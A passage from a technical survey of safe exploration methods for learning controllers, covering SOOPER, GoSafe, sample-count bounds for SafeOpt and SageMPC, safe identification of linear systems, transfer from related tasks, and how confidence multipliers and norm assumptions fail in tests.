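The experimenter sets α and ξ, and the method tests both conditions with lower confidence bounds. The end time does not affect how informative the measurement is and only has to be late enough for the system to have returned. For example, a drone may take its most useful measurement in a gust after 6 seconds but still have to fly until it is near its starting point.

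The first condition applies to each moment separately, so every run could be outside the safe region at some point while the condition still holds. With α = 0.1, for example, a different tenth of the runs could be outside the region at each of ten moments. An engineer who cannot accept even a brief violation needs a limit on the probability that a run ever leaves the region.

The experiment simulated an object moving in a square 20 units wide, with random gusts that were strongest around one point. The object moved in two chosen directions, one after the other, and a controller then steered it back towards a disc of radius 2.5 at the centre. With α = ξ = 0.1, the method tried a much smaller range of controls in 1,000 rounds than with looser limits. Exploration slowed where the probability of safety was close to the limit, because the model has to be very accurate there before the method can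 classify a control as safe. Thin safety margins cause the same difficulty for certified balls.

The mean squared error of the predicted safety probabilities, over the whole range of controls, was 0.70 with the strictest limits and 0.002 with no limits. Most of the error under strict limits probably comes from underestimating the safety of unexplored controls, because the predictions fall to zero far from the data. The paper tests the method on only this one system and does not compare it with other methods.

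### Falling back on a cautious controller

All these planners have to find a safe return path, which takes a lot of computation for a robot with many joints or a camera. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) replaces the planned return with a cautious controller that the engineer already has, perhaps from a simulator or old data. Its method, SOOPER, lets a new controller act as long as the cautious one could still take over in time.

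Safety has a different meaning here. Each state and action has a cost, for example for touching an obstacle, and the expected total cost of a run must not exceed a budget d. Before each action a in state s at time t, the robot checks whether

cost so far + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d.

Q is a cautious estimate of the future cost if the robot takes this action and then hands over to the cautious controller. The factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later costs less weight. If the condition fails, the cautious controller takes over. For example, with a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the robot may take an action with an estimated further cost of 3 but not one with 5 (ignoring γ). SOOPER makes Q cautious by using the average model and adding a penalty wherever that model is uncertain, so it doesn't have to search for the worst plausible model.

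The new controller practises in a simulation based on the learned model. A practice run ends at the point where the cautious controller would take over, and the new controller is then credited with what the cautious one could expect to earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid the handover whenever it can do better safely. It also earns a bonus for visiting uncertain states:

reward + (λ_explore + λ_expand) · σ_n.

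The first weight favours seeking better behaviour among the controllers already known to be safe, and the second favours enlarging that group. Both weights multiply the same uncertainty, so only their sum affects what the robot does. Wendl and colleagues combine the two aims because a robot that expands the safe group first, as in StageOpt, may perform badly until it finishes. Their theorem bounds the total performance loss over all runs, while safety holds in every run with probability at least 1 − δ.

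The theorem relies on the strong assumption that, from every state, the cautious controller's expected cost is no higher than that of the best safe controller. A controller that is safe only from its usual starting point might not be able to rescue a robot that the new controller has taken somewhere else.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the cautious controller came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. They compared it with SAILR, which also hands over to a backup controller, and with two standard methods, CRPO and a primal-dual method, that don't guarantee safety during learning. All methods started from the same cautious controller, and each ran five times per task. Only SOOPER kept its cost within the budget throughout learning on all five tasks. Its final performance at least matched that of every other method that stayed within the budget.

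SOOPER also stayed within its budget on a task with camera images as input and on one where the cautious controller was learned from 2 million recorded steps. In the strongest test, a real remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, SOOPER achieved roughly twice the cautious controller's reward and kept the average cost within the budget.

These tasks are far larger than a grid or an exact Gaussian process could handle. SOOPER instead uses a group of neural networks and takes their disagreement as the uncertainty, so its guarantee holds only if that disagreement is large enough to cover the true error. A limit on expected cost is also weaker than requiring q(x) ≥ 0 at every step. If a collision has a cost of 100, a controller that collides in one run out of 20 has an average cost of 5 and stays within a limit of 10. That collision rate may be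 acceptable for a model car that hits a tyre, but not for a machine that a single collision would wreck.

### Trying uncertified settings with a backup ready

SOOPER lets a robot try a new controller that nobody has yet shown to be safe on its own. The same idea can also let a search reach safe areas that are separate from the one where it started, which SafeOpt cannot do. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) observe in *GoSafe* that SafeOpt treats a trial as impossible to interrupt. On a robot, a computer can monitor the state during the trial and switch to a backup controller before anything goes wrong.

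GoSafe therefore has to know from which states each backup works. Its safety function q(a, x) is the smallest safety margin along the whole trajectory that starts in state x under controller setting a. It certifies pairs of settings and states with the union rule, using one Lipschitz constant for each part. A new pair (a′, x′) joins the certified region if some certified pair (a, x) satisfies

l_n(a, x) − L_a · ‖a − a′‖ − L_x · (‖x − x′‖ + μ) ≥ 0,

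where μ allows for rounding the state to a grid. The algorithm works in three stages:

1. It runs SafeOpt on the controller settings, always starting the robot in the same state.
2. When that brings no further progress, it also varies the starting state and enlarges the set of certified pairs. This shows from which states a certified setting can rescue the robot.
3. When this set stops growing too, it tries uncertified settings anywhere in the range, starting from certified states. If the robot is about to leave the states from which a backup can rescue it, the backup takes over.

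If a trial in the third stage needs no rescue, GoSafe has found a new safe setting, which may lie in a separate safe area. GoSafe then returns to the first two stages to explore that area. Starting the third stage too early would waste trials, because the backup would interrupt many of them while the set of states it can handle is still small.

GoSafe can cross a gap between safe regions of controller settings, but it keeps the robot's state among those from which a certified backup can rescue it. It could not take a rover across a ravine to safe ground on the other side, because the rover would have to pass through unsafe states.

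GoSafe needs more assumptions than SafeOpt. The computer must be able to measure the robot's full state and switch controllers quickly enough to prevent harm. The damage must come from the states the robot passes through, not from the setting itself. The engineer must also supply a safe first setting, suitable kernels and both Lipschitz constants. Under further conditions on the robot's motion, Baumann and colleagues prove that GoSafe finds the best safe setting overall.

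They demonstrated GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum, which hangs from a rotating arm and has to be balanced upright. GoSafe searches over states as well as controller settings, which makes the problem much larger. The pendulum's state has four variables, two angles and two speeds. With two controller settings and 20 grid values for each quantity, SafeOpt, which searches only the settings, has to consider 400 points, while GoSafe has to consider 64 million. Sukhija and colleagues (2023) later developed GoSafeOpt to make this kind of search practical for larger systems.

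## How many samples are needed

SageMPC stops exploring when every point the robot can safely visit has an interval narrower than ε. Prajapat and colleagues prove that a safe method reaches this stage after a finite number of samples, and they derive a formula for the maximum number.

### From widths to a number of samples

The proof compares what each sample must reveal with the total there is to learn. Suppose the experimenter always samples at a certified point whose interval has a width of at least ε, and has done so n times. The argument has four steps:

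1. Each squared width is at least ε², so the n squared widths add up to at least nε².
2. The width at a point is at most 2√β_n times the model's standard deviation there. If the variance just before a sample is v, the squared width is therefore at most 4β_n v.
3. A sample at a point with variance v provides ½ log(1 + v/σ²) of information. Since v is at most 1, it is no larger than log(1 + v/σ²) / log(1 + 1/σ²). Each squared width is therefore at most Cβ_n times the information in that sample, with C = 8/log(1 + σ⁻²).
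4. The information from all n samples adds up to at most the information capacity γ_n, so the squared widths add up to at most Cβ_nγ_n.

The first and last steps together give nε² ≤ Cβ_nγ_n, or

n / (β_nγ_n) ≤ C / ε².

If β_nγ_n grows more slowly than n, the left-hand side eventually exceeds the right-hand side. The largest n that satisfies the inequality is the maximum number of samples needed for every certified point to have a width below ε.

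### How much there is to learn

The information capacity is the largest value that

½ log det(I + K_n/σ²)

can take for any choice of n points, where K_n is again the table of similarities among them. Near-duplicate points make the determinant smaller, so the maximum comes from points that overlap as little as possible.

The simplest case is the linear kernel k(x, x′) = xᵀx′, whose functions are weighted sums of the coordinates. In two dimensions, with all points within distance 1 of the origin, the most informative plan takes half the samples at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1). Each half contributes ½ ln(1 + n/(2σ²)) to γ_n. With σ = 0.1, γ_n = ln(1 + 50n), which is 8.5 after 100 samples and 13.1 after 10,000.

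More flexible kernels leave more to learn. The table gives the best known growth rates in d dimensions, without constants. The last column accounts for β_n growing in proportion to γ_n, so the bound requires γ_n² to grow more slowly than n.

| Kernel | Growth of γ_n | When the bound is finite |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | d · log n | always |
| Squared exponential | (log n)^(d+1) | always |
| Matérn with smoothness ν | n^(d/(2ν+d)), up to logarithms | if d is less than 2ν |

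For the Matérn kernel with the common choice ν = 5/2, these rates satisfy the growth condition only in four or fewer dimensions, although Prajapat and colleagues describe the condition as not restrictive and name the Matérn kernel among those that satisfy it. The squared exponential kernel satisfies it in any number of dimensions, but in six dimensions (log n)^7 is about 5.6 million at n = 10,000, so the bound may become finite only at very large values of n.

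The condition can also fail because of β_n. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* requires its confidence factor to grow no faster than √n for exploration to end in finite time. It does not prove this bound and examines the growth in only one specific case.

### A worked value

Take the two-dimensional linear kernel with σ = 0.1, a tolerance ε = 0.1, a norm bound B = 1 and a failure probability δ = 0.01. Prajapat and colleagues use the confidence factor

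√β_n = B + 4σ√(γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here C = 8/ln(101) ≈ 1.73, so n/(β_nγ_n) can be at most about 173. At n = 18,000, γ_n is 13.7 and β_n is 7.6, so the ratio is just below 173. The largest permitted n is about 18,100.

Increasing accuracy by halving ε raises the limit to about 84,500, while increasing confidence by making δ a hundred times smaller raises it only to about 21,100.

The bound of 18,100 samples is so large mostly because of the inequality in the third step of the proof. This inequality is exact when the variance is 1, as it is for a first sample, but late in the run the variances are small and it understates the information in each sample by a factor of more than 20. A sample taken where the width is at least ε provides information of at least ½ log(1 + ε²/(4β_nσ²)). With this exact expression, the same argument gives a bound of about 560 samples. That bound still covers runs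 with poorly chosen points. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both certified from the start, 25 measurements at each, or 50 in total, bring every width below 0.1.

The theorem gives an upper bound on the number of samples, and experiments have used far fewer, often on harder functions. The tests of SafeOpt by Sui and colleagues, the pendulum run of Berkenkamp and colleagues and the simulated car's route around its large obstacle each took between 100 and 300 samples. Some experiments also stopped after a fixed number of samples, however wide the confidence intervals still were, and used a smaller β_n than the theory requires.

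The bound guarantees that exploration ends, and it shows how the number of samples depends on accuracy, noise and the kernel. It can't be used to choose between sampling rules, because it is the same for every rule that samples where the width is at least ε. For example, the bound is the same whether an experimenter starts with the interior or the edge. It also doesn't predict how large the certified region will be after 50 or 100 samples, which an experimenter with a limited budget needs to know.

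### Why a finer grid made the older bounds worse

The corresponding theorem for SafeOpt has an extra factor on the right-hand side:

n / (β_nγ_n) ≥ C · (|R̄_0(S_0)| + 1) / ε².

The smallest n that satisfies this is enough. The vertical bars denote the number of grid points in R̄_0(S_0), the largest region a learner without error could reach. On a 50-by-50 grid with half the points reachable, the factor is 1,251. Halving the grid spacing raises it to about 5,000, although the function is no harder to learn. If the experimenter certifies points whose own lower bound is at least zero, as well as those inside the certified balls, the factor becomes the number of points in the whole grid.

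Berkenkamp and colleagues' bound for regions of attraction has the same factor, multiplied by the square of the steepest slope of V. The slope appears because computing V̇ can multiply an error in the motion by that amount. Sui and colleagues' bound for StageOpt also depends on the size of the reachable region.

The factor arises because these proofs divide the run into stages, each of which ends when the region grows. The widths have to fall below ε within a stage, and the bound includes the full number of samples for this in every stage, ignoring any earlier data. Since the region may grow by only one grid point at a time, there can be as many stages as reachable points.

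Prajapat and colleagues count samples over the whole run instead. Every sample with a width of at least ε uses up part of the same γ_n, whichever stage it belongs to, so their bound doesn't depend on the number of stages. It therefore has no grid factor and also applies to continuous spaces.

The choice of β_n matters even more. The 2015 SafeOpt paper uses β_n = 2B + 300γ_n log³(n/δ). With this formula and the worked example's numbers, the limit is about 1.9 trillion samples, even without the grid factor. Better confidence intervals have therefore reduced the theoretical count far more than any change in where to sample.

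A more recent proof also goes in stages but needs fewer of them. *Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery* (2026) analyses sampling at the most uncertain certified point. Once the uncertainty in the region is small enough, the region grows by a full application of the reachability operator, which can add many points at once. Repeating the argument H times shows that the region comes to include everything reachable in H steps. The paper also measures information capacity only over the valid points, since a safe method never samples anywhere else.

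### What no method can avoid

An upper bound may be large because the problem is hard or because the proof is loose. Lower bounds help show which. The simplest lower bound comes from measuring a single setting. With σ = 0.1, an ordinary 99% confidence interval for one value narrows to a width of 0.1 after 27 measurements. Halving the width takes four times as many measurements, so choosing settings more cleverly cannot remove the factor 1/ε² from the bound.

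*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* proves a lower bound on the number of samples a robot needs to learn its own motion. The proof uses a result by Scarlett and colleagues about finding the highest value of an unknown function from noisy measurements. It turns any such search into a problem of learning a robot's motion, so a method that learned the motion with too few samples would also solve the search with fewer samples than their result allows. The original result assumes normally distributed noise, but the robot's noise has a fixed limit, so the proof counts any noise value beyond that limit as a failure and adjusts the probabilities.

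For the squared exponential kernel, the minimum in Scarlett and colleagues' result grows like

(σ²/ε²) · (log(B/ε))^(d/2),

and for a Matérn kernel like (σ²/ε²) · (B/ε)^(d/ν). With ν = 5/2 in six dimensions, halving ε multiplies the second expression by about 21. In high dimensions, then, much of the cost belongs to the problem itself and not to the proof.

This minimum applies whether or not the experimenter has to stay safe. Staying safe requires more samples in a corridor one unit long with a thin margin throughout, like the flat stretch discussed earlier. If the margin is 0.05, L = 2 and the measurements are exact, a safe experimenter moves the edge forward by at most 0.025 per sample and needs 40 samples to cross. An experimenter who could sample anywhere would place the balls side by side and need only 20.

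### Exact counts for linear systems

In the worked example, q depends on only two unknown coefficients, so two exact measurements in different directions would determine it completely. All the other samples are needed because of noise. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023), in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, study the noise-free case for systems that move in discrete steps,

x_{t+1} = A x_t,

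where the state x has d components and A is an unknown d-by-d matrix. The engineer knows the permitted region, which has flat sides, and a set U_0 of matrices that contains A, described by linear inequalities. The engineer does not know where the system will go from a given start.

After k measurements, U_k contains every matrix in U_0 that agrees with all of them. A starting state is safe for one step if it lies in the permitted region and every matrix in U_k keeps the next state there too. If A is in U_0, safety is certain, so no confidence intervals or δ are needed.

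#### The linear programme

U_k usually contains infinitely many matrices, so a computer cannot test them one by one. Suppose one side of the permitted region requires hᵀx ≤ b. The next state satisfies this for every matrix in U_k if

max over A in U_k of hᵀAx ≤ b.

For a fixed x, finding this maximum is a linear programme, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which computers can solve quickly. But here the computer must find x at the same time, which makes the problem harder.

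Ahmadi and colleagues use duality to get around this. The maximum is at most b exactly when some weighted sum of the known facts about A proves it. These facts are the inequalities that define U_0, which must have non-negative weights, and the measurements so far, which can have weights of either sign. The computer can therefore search for x and the weights together in one larger linear programme. Among the safe starts, it picks the one that minimises a cost function supplied by the engineer.

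#### A system with two components

One example can be worked by hand. Both components of the state must stay between 1 and 3. The diagonal entries of A lie between 1 and 2, and the other two lie between 0 and 1. The true matrix, which the engineer does not know, has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1).

From a start (x₁, x₂), the first component of the next state is a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂. The engineer knows that a₁₁ ≤ 2 and a₁₂ ≤ 1. Multiplying these bounds by x₁ and x₂ and adding them gives an upper limit of 2x₁ + x₂. This limit must be at most 3, and since neither component may be below 1, the only safe start is (1, 1).

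The engineer starts the system there and observes (1, 2). The first row of A must sum to 1, so it is (1, 0). The second row sums to 2, so it has the form (t, 2 − t) for some t between 0 and 1. A start is now safe for every such t if both components are at least 1, x₂ is at most 1.5 and x₁ + x₂ is at most 3. The set of safe starts has grown from a single point to a region of area 0.375.

The second measurement can be at (2, 1), which was not a safe start before. The system moves to (2, 3), so 2 + t = 3 and t = 1. The engineer now knows A exactly, and the set of safe starts grows to its full area of 0.5. A plan fixed in advance would have failed, because it could have used only (1, 1).

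#### Proving that safe learning is impossible

Suppose instead that the first row of A were (2, 1). The first measurement, at (1, 1), would then give (3, 2), which would determine that row but leave the second uncertain. The only safe start would still be (1, 1), and measuring there again would add no information.

The algorithm detects such cases. In each round it looks for a safe start that is linearly independent of the earlier ones (not a weighted sum of them). If there is none, the measurements already taken determine the results at all safe starts, so no further safe measurement can rule out a matrix or make a new start safe. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if this happens while more than one matrix remains, no method can safely identify A. The same is true if longer trajectories are allowed, because their first step must also be safe.

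The certificate is about the matrix A, not the size of the safe region. In the modified example, (1, 1) is the only safe start, so the engineer already knows the whole safe region even though the second row of A is still unknown.

#### The number of trajectories

Every new start is linearly independent of the earlier ones, and d independent starts determine A, so d one-step trajectories are enough whenever safe learning is possible. If A lies in the interior of U_0, even a method that ignores safety needs at least d trajectories, so safety adds no samples here, unlike in the corridor.

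A longer trajectory includes several measurements, since each state along it is the start of another step. This reduces the number of trajectories.

| Steps per trajectory | Trajectories needed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most d | safe learning is possible |
| 2 | d/2, rounded up | U_0 is an ellipsoid, and the starts known to be safe for two steps fill some volume |
| Unlimited | 1 | the starts known to be safe forever fill some volume |

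The last two rows hold for almost every matrix, provided the starts include a random component. The identity matrix is an exception because the state never moves, so a longer trajectory repeats the same measurement. For the last row, the first d steps contain all the information. To compute a set of starts that are safe forever, the method also requires that the permitted region be bounded, with the resting point in its interior, and that every matrix in U_0 bring the system back to rest. Even then, the exact set is too hard to compute, so the algorithm uses a smaller set inside it.

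The total number of observed steps is about d whether trajectories are one-step, two-step or unlimited, so longer trajectories mainly reduce the number of restarts. In 100 random two-dimensional examples, the average total cost of the starts was 3.53 with one-step trajectories, 1.95 with two-step ones and 2.02 with unlimited ones. The average is slightly higher for unlimited trajectories than for two-step ones because fewer starts stay safe forever than stay safe for two steps.

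The counts depend on exact measurements and exactly linear motion. Ahmadi and colleagues extend the safety test, but not the counts, to bounded noise, disturbances and some nonlinear systems. For a nonlinear example with four components, they fitted an approximate model to 30 measurements instead of 4.

### Borrowing measurements from a related task

Knowing that the motion is linear reduces the number of samples needed because there is less to learn. Data from an earlier machine or a simulation can do the same. In the worked example, suppose the experimenter knows an earlier machine's safety function exactly, and the new machine's differs from it by a linear function a fifth as large. The experimenter then has to learn only the difference, so the prior variance falls from 1 to 0.04. The same derivation then gives a limit of about 890 samples instead of 18,100.

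Li and colleagues' method, which used data from an earlier task to cross an unsafe gap, can use a model of this form. The model treats the new task as the earlier one plus a difference and learns both from data. Li and colleagues compared their method with the same kind of safe learning without data from the earlier task. In three sets of simulated problems, they chose cases with at least two separate safe areas and counted how many of them each method reached.

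| Problem | Borrowed measurements | Initial measurements | New measurements | Areas reached with borrowed data | Areas reached without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random functions, 1 input | 100 | 10 | 50 | 1.79 | 1.00 |
| Random functions, 2 inputs | 250 | 20 | 100 | 2.77 | 1.29 |
| Branin function, 2 inputs | 100 | 20 | 100 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Without borrowed data, more samples would probably not have closed this difference, because the gaps stop the expansion. But on a three-input test function and a two-input engine model, both methods eventually covered the safe area, and borrowed data reduced the number of new measurements needed. Li and colleagues show this reduction in charts but don't give a number.

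They also tested the method on recorded data from two related engines, with 13 inputs, 500 borrowed measurements and 200 new ones. The model used a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, for which the growth rates above give no finite limit in 13 dimensions. In practice, the method again needed far fewer new measurements to explore the safe region when it used the borrowed data.

The total number of measurements did not fall in these comparisons, because each test used at least as many borrowed measurements as new ones. The method is useful when the borrowed data already exist or come from a simulator in which failures do no harm. It takes more computing time, although Li and colleagues reduce this by processing the borrowed data only once. In the 13-input test, the last round of fitting took 19 seconds with this shortcut and 503 seconds without it, compared with 10 seconds for the method that borrows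 no data.

If the two tasks are unrelated, the borrowed data may bring no benefit or make the model worse. A more flexible model of how the tasks are related is not necessarily safer. The most flexible one in the 13-input test had many parameters to fit and was overconfident at first. It classified too many unsafe settings as safe, and this improved only after 100 new measurements, when Li and colleagues refitted its parameters.

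## The risk of leaving the safe set

Most of the methods above guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, q(x_n) ≥ 0 for every sample of the run. Here q is fixed, and the probability comes from the measurement noise. If δ = 0.01 and an experimenter repeats the whole exploration 1,000 times on the same machine, then on average at most 10 of those runs would include an unsafe sample. The guarantee does not limit how many unsafe samples those runs include or how much damage they do.

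It holds only if all of the following are true:

- q belongs to the family of functions of the chosen kernel, including its length scale.
- The norm of q is at most B.
- The noise behaves as the model assumes.
- q changes by at most L per unit of distance, if the method uses L.
- Every point in the seed set is safe.

Chance enters the proof only in the theorem that all the intervals contain q with probability at least 1 − δ, and the later steps are deterministic. For example, in their proof for several safety conditions, Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the intervals contain the true functions, and conclude that the certified region cannot extend beyond what a learner with perfect knowledge could reach. An unsafe sample can therefore occur only if the noise was unusually misleading or an assumption was false, and δ bounds the probability of only the first.

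If p is the probability that at least one assumption is false, the total risk can be as high as about δ + p. If an engineer estimates p at 5% and sets δ to 0.1%, that is 5.1%. Making δ ten times smaller only reduces it to about 5.0%. Repeating the run does not help, because a norm bound that is too small for a machine is too small in every run on that machine.

### Multipliers in theory and in practice

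The multiplier √β_n sets how many standard deviations each interval extends on either side of the prediction. In their work on regions of attraction, Berkenkamp and colleagues use the same older theorem as the 2015 SafeOpt paper. Under the theorem's formula, given in the previous section, β_n grows with the number of samples, but they fixed √β_n at 2 in their pendulum simulation. The SageMPC simulations fixed β_n at 3, which gives a multiplier of about 1.7. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* lists more examples, including SMDP with a multiplier of 2, GoSafe with 3 and GoSafeOpt with 4.

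The same paper recommends a much smaller multiplier that still has a proof. It follows from a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and, when the model uses the true noise variance σ², reads

√β_n = B + √( ln det(I + K_n/σ²) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

The determinant measures how much the samples taken so far reveal, so a computer can calculate it from the data without knowing γ_n.

The table shows how the multiplier affects the distance from the sample over which the lower bound stays above zero. It uses the earlier single-sample example, with a measured value of 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.01. Where the multiplier comes from a theorem, δ = 0.01.

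| Source of the multiplier | √β_n | Certified distance, in length scales |
|---|---|---|
| β_n fixed at 3 | 1.7 | 0.43 |
| √β_n fixed at 2 | 2 | 0.37 |
| √β_n fixed at 3 | 3 | 0.24 |
| Newer theorem with B = 1 | 4.7 | 0.13 |
| Newer theorem with B = 5 | 8.7 | none |
| Older theorem with B = 1 | 260 | none |

Wider intervals make violations rarer but slow the growth of the region. Raising the multiplier from 2 to 4.7 cuts the certified distance to about a third. With B = 5, one measurement is not enough to certify even the point it measures. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* shows the same effect in an example where the assumed norm was five times the true one and the algorithm could not certify any setting.

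The multiplier in the newer theorem also grows as samples come in. For the two-dimensional linear kernel of the previous section, it can reach 6.1 after 100 samples and 7.0 after 10,000. (The formula used there for the sample count gives smaller values. The published theorem of that form requires the model's noise variance to be at least 1, and in these examples it is 0.01.)

### Confidence at one point and at all points

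In a normal distribution, 95.4% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean, so a multiplier of 2 gives about 95% confidence at one point chosen in advance. A safe method relies on the intervals at every point it certifies, and again after every sample, so its overall confidence can be lower.

If each interval had a 95.4% chance of containing the true value and the errors at 100 points were independent, the chance that all 100 intervals contained it would be 0.954^100, or about 1%. A multiplier of 3 gives 99.7% at each point but only about 76% for all 100 together. In practice, neighbouring points have related errors, so the chance falls less than this, but the normal distribution at each point isn't enough to calculate how much less.

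Wang and colleagues make this mistake in their quadrotor study. They equate multipliers of 2 and 3 with 95.5% and 99.7% confidence, then state that the barrier condition holds with the corresponding probability at all states.

A second problem arises even at a single point. The 95% figure treats q as a random draw from the Gaussian process, but the guarantee is about one fixed function. If the norm of q is 10, q can be as high as 10 or as low as −10 at a point where the model has a standard deviation of 1 before any data. An interval of two standard deviations misses such a value in every run. Even with noise-free measurements, the proven bound on the error is B standard deviations, so a multiplier of 2 is enough only if the norm is at most 2.

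### How often the guarantees fail in tests

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* measures how much these shortcuts matter. It generates 100 functions of one variable with a norm of 10 and a squared exponential kernel. For each function, it draws 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements and checks whether intervals with a multiplier of 2 contain the whole function. On average, the intervals did not contain the whole function for 27% of the sets, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points between functions.

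As described, the measurements were taken between 0 and 1, but the check covered −2 to 2. Many of the misses may therefore lie far from the data, where a safe method would not have certified anything. The paper's second test is more relevant because it runs SafeOpt itself and counts unsafe samples. It again uses 100 functions with a norm of 10, and it runs each method 10,000 times per function, with 20 samples per run and δ = 0.01. Quality is the value of the final chosen setting, on a scale where the safety threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

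| Method | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, all functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too large) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

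The guarantee has to hold for every function that satisfies the assumptions, so δ should be compared with the figures for the worst function. An engineer with one machine cannot average its risk with that of 99 easier ones. For the worst function, the risk was almost 29 times the permitted 1% with a fixed multiplier of 2, and 13 times the permitted level with a norm bound a quarter of the true value.

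With B set to the correct norm, SafeOpt had no unsafe runs in a million, although δ allowed 10,000. The theorem is therefore still more cautious than these functions require, and this caution kept three runs in ten from getting started. Doubling B raised this to nearly seven in ten.

SafeOpt also took unsafe samples when the model's length scale was four times too long, even though its multiplier came from the theorem. The paper gives the rate as 12.57% of all runs but also as 943 of 10,000 for the worst function. These figures conflict, because the average across functions cannot exceed the rate for the worst one, but either is roughly ten times what δ allows. A length scale five times too short slowed the search instead. Using a squared exponential kernel for functions from a rougher Matérn family made little difference to performance as long as the length scale was right.

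The paper concludes that SafeOpt, as people use it in practice, is cautious rather than safe in the strict sense.

### Relying on a Lipschitz bound instead

LoSBO did best in the table because it does not use its Gaussian process for certification. The experimenter can therefore keep the multiplier at 2, or change it during a run, without risking a violation. If L and the noise limit E are right, no δ is needed.

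The comparison gave LoSBO an advantage by setting its L only 10% above the steepest slope of each test function, since few engineers know a slope that precisely. In the earlier example on a line, doubling L roughly doubled the number of samples. LoSBO also has no proof that it eventually explores everything it could, and the paper suggests that it may get stuck on some functions, although this didn't happen in the tests.

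The noise limit E also needs care, because normally distributed noise has no upper limit and any E will eventually be too small. With E set at three standard deviations, there is a 13% chance that at least one of 100 readings is too high by more than E. Setting E at 3.7 standard deviations reduces this to about 1%. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* advises some users to double E even when the noise has a known limit. Near the edge of the safe set, a safe setting can return a reading below the threshold, and this false alarm might trigger an emergency stop on a real machine.

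LoSBO needs a grid, which makes it impractical beyond about three dimensions. The paper therefore adds a variant, LoS-GP-UCB. LoSBO's certified region is a union of balls around the samples, so the variant searches each ball separately for the point with the highest upper bound, then picks the best result. It performed slightly worse than LoSBO in one dimension, and the paper also runs it on test functions with up to ten dimensions.

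### Which assumptions an engineer can defend

Using L and E instead of B still requires prior knowledge. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* argues that every guarantee has to assume some restriction on the unknown function, since no useful bound holds for arbitrarily complex functions. The person responsible for the machine therefore needs grounds to believe that the restriction holds.

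*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* argues that practitioners should be able to understand a safety assumption and relate it to what they already know. Suppose a cart must stop before a wall, and q is its distance from the wall minus its braking distance v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a its deceleration. For a fixed distance, the slope of q with respect to v has magnitude at most the top speed divided by a. The top speed and deceleration can both come from a data sheet. If they are 2 and 1, the bound on the slope is L = 2.

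The same function has no finite norm under the squared exponential kernel, because that kernel's family contains no polynomial except zero. No valid B therefore exists for this kernel. Functions in the family can approximate q arbitrarily closely, but their norms may grow without limit as the approximation improves.

A Lipschitz constant L can also be too large to be useful. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* gives the example of a system in which each state is a times the last. After 100,000 steps, the state shrinks to about 0.00005 of its starting value if a = 0.9999, but grows about 22,000-fold if a = 1.0001. If q depends directly on the final state, changing the setting a by 0.0002 can change q by thousands, which makes L very large and the certified balls tiny. The paper uses the example to show why norms can be large near unsafe settings, but it applies equally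 to L.

An engineer can therefore best defend a value for L when q measures a physical quantity whose rate of change has a known limit. A biological response may have no such limit, but a physician may have records from earlier patients and could argue that the next patient will resemble them. That is an assumption about how likely different functions are, and several of the newer methods depend on assumptions of this kind.

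### Estimating the norm from data

Measurements alone give only a lower bound on the norm of q. If the measurements are noise-free, this bound is the smallest norm of any function in the family that passes through all of them, and a computer can calculate it.

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, use the way this smallest norm grows as the measurements get denser. Let h be the largest distance from any point to the nearest measurement. They fit the curve

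c − c′h^b

to the squared norms and take √c as their estimate. If the squared norm is 3.2 at h = 0.4, 3.6 at h = 0.2 and 3.8 at h = 0.1, for example, the curve is 4 − 2h and the estimated norm is 2. A second algorithm adds up the remaining increases to get an upper bound.

This method replaces knowledge of B with the assumption that q is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, though the user does not have to know how much smoother. The theory covers kernels such as the Matérn kernel but not the squared exponential one. The method also needs noise-free measurements throughout the domain, all of which must be safe to take. That is realistic for a function that a computer calculates, but someone exploring a real machine does not yet know where they can safely measure. Wenzel and colleagues describe their work as a significant step and say that no general solution exists yet.

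*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* estimates the norm during exploration, from noisy samples. After each sample, the procedure is as follows:

1. The computer generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements, allowing for noise.
2. It calculates the norm of each function and sorts them.
3. It discards as many of the largest norms as a statistical formula permits and uses the largest remaining one as B.

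With the paper's settings, the formula permits discarding nearly 80 of the 1,000 norms. A neural network also estimates the norm, and its estimate can raise B but not lower it.

The new assumption is that the norm of q and the norms of the random functions come from the same probability distribution. The paper acknowledges that nobody can sample from the true distribution of q, so the random functions amount to a prior belief about q. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for only 2. But these functions were generated in much the same way as the random functions, so the test is better evidence that the procedure works than that the assumption holds.

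The guarantee is also weaker than δ alone suggests. With 99% confidence in the random draws, B is large enough with probability at least 90%, and the intervals then hold with probability at least 99%. The probability that both conditions hold is therefore at least about 89%, so the theorem allows an unsafe run about one time in nine.

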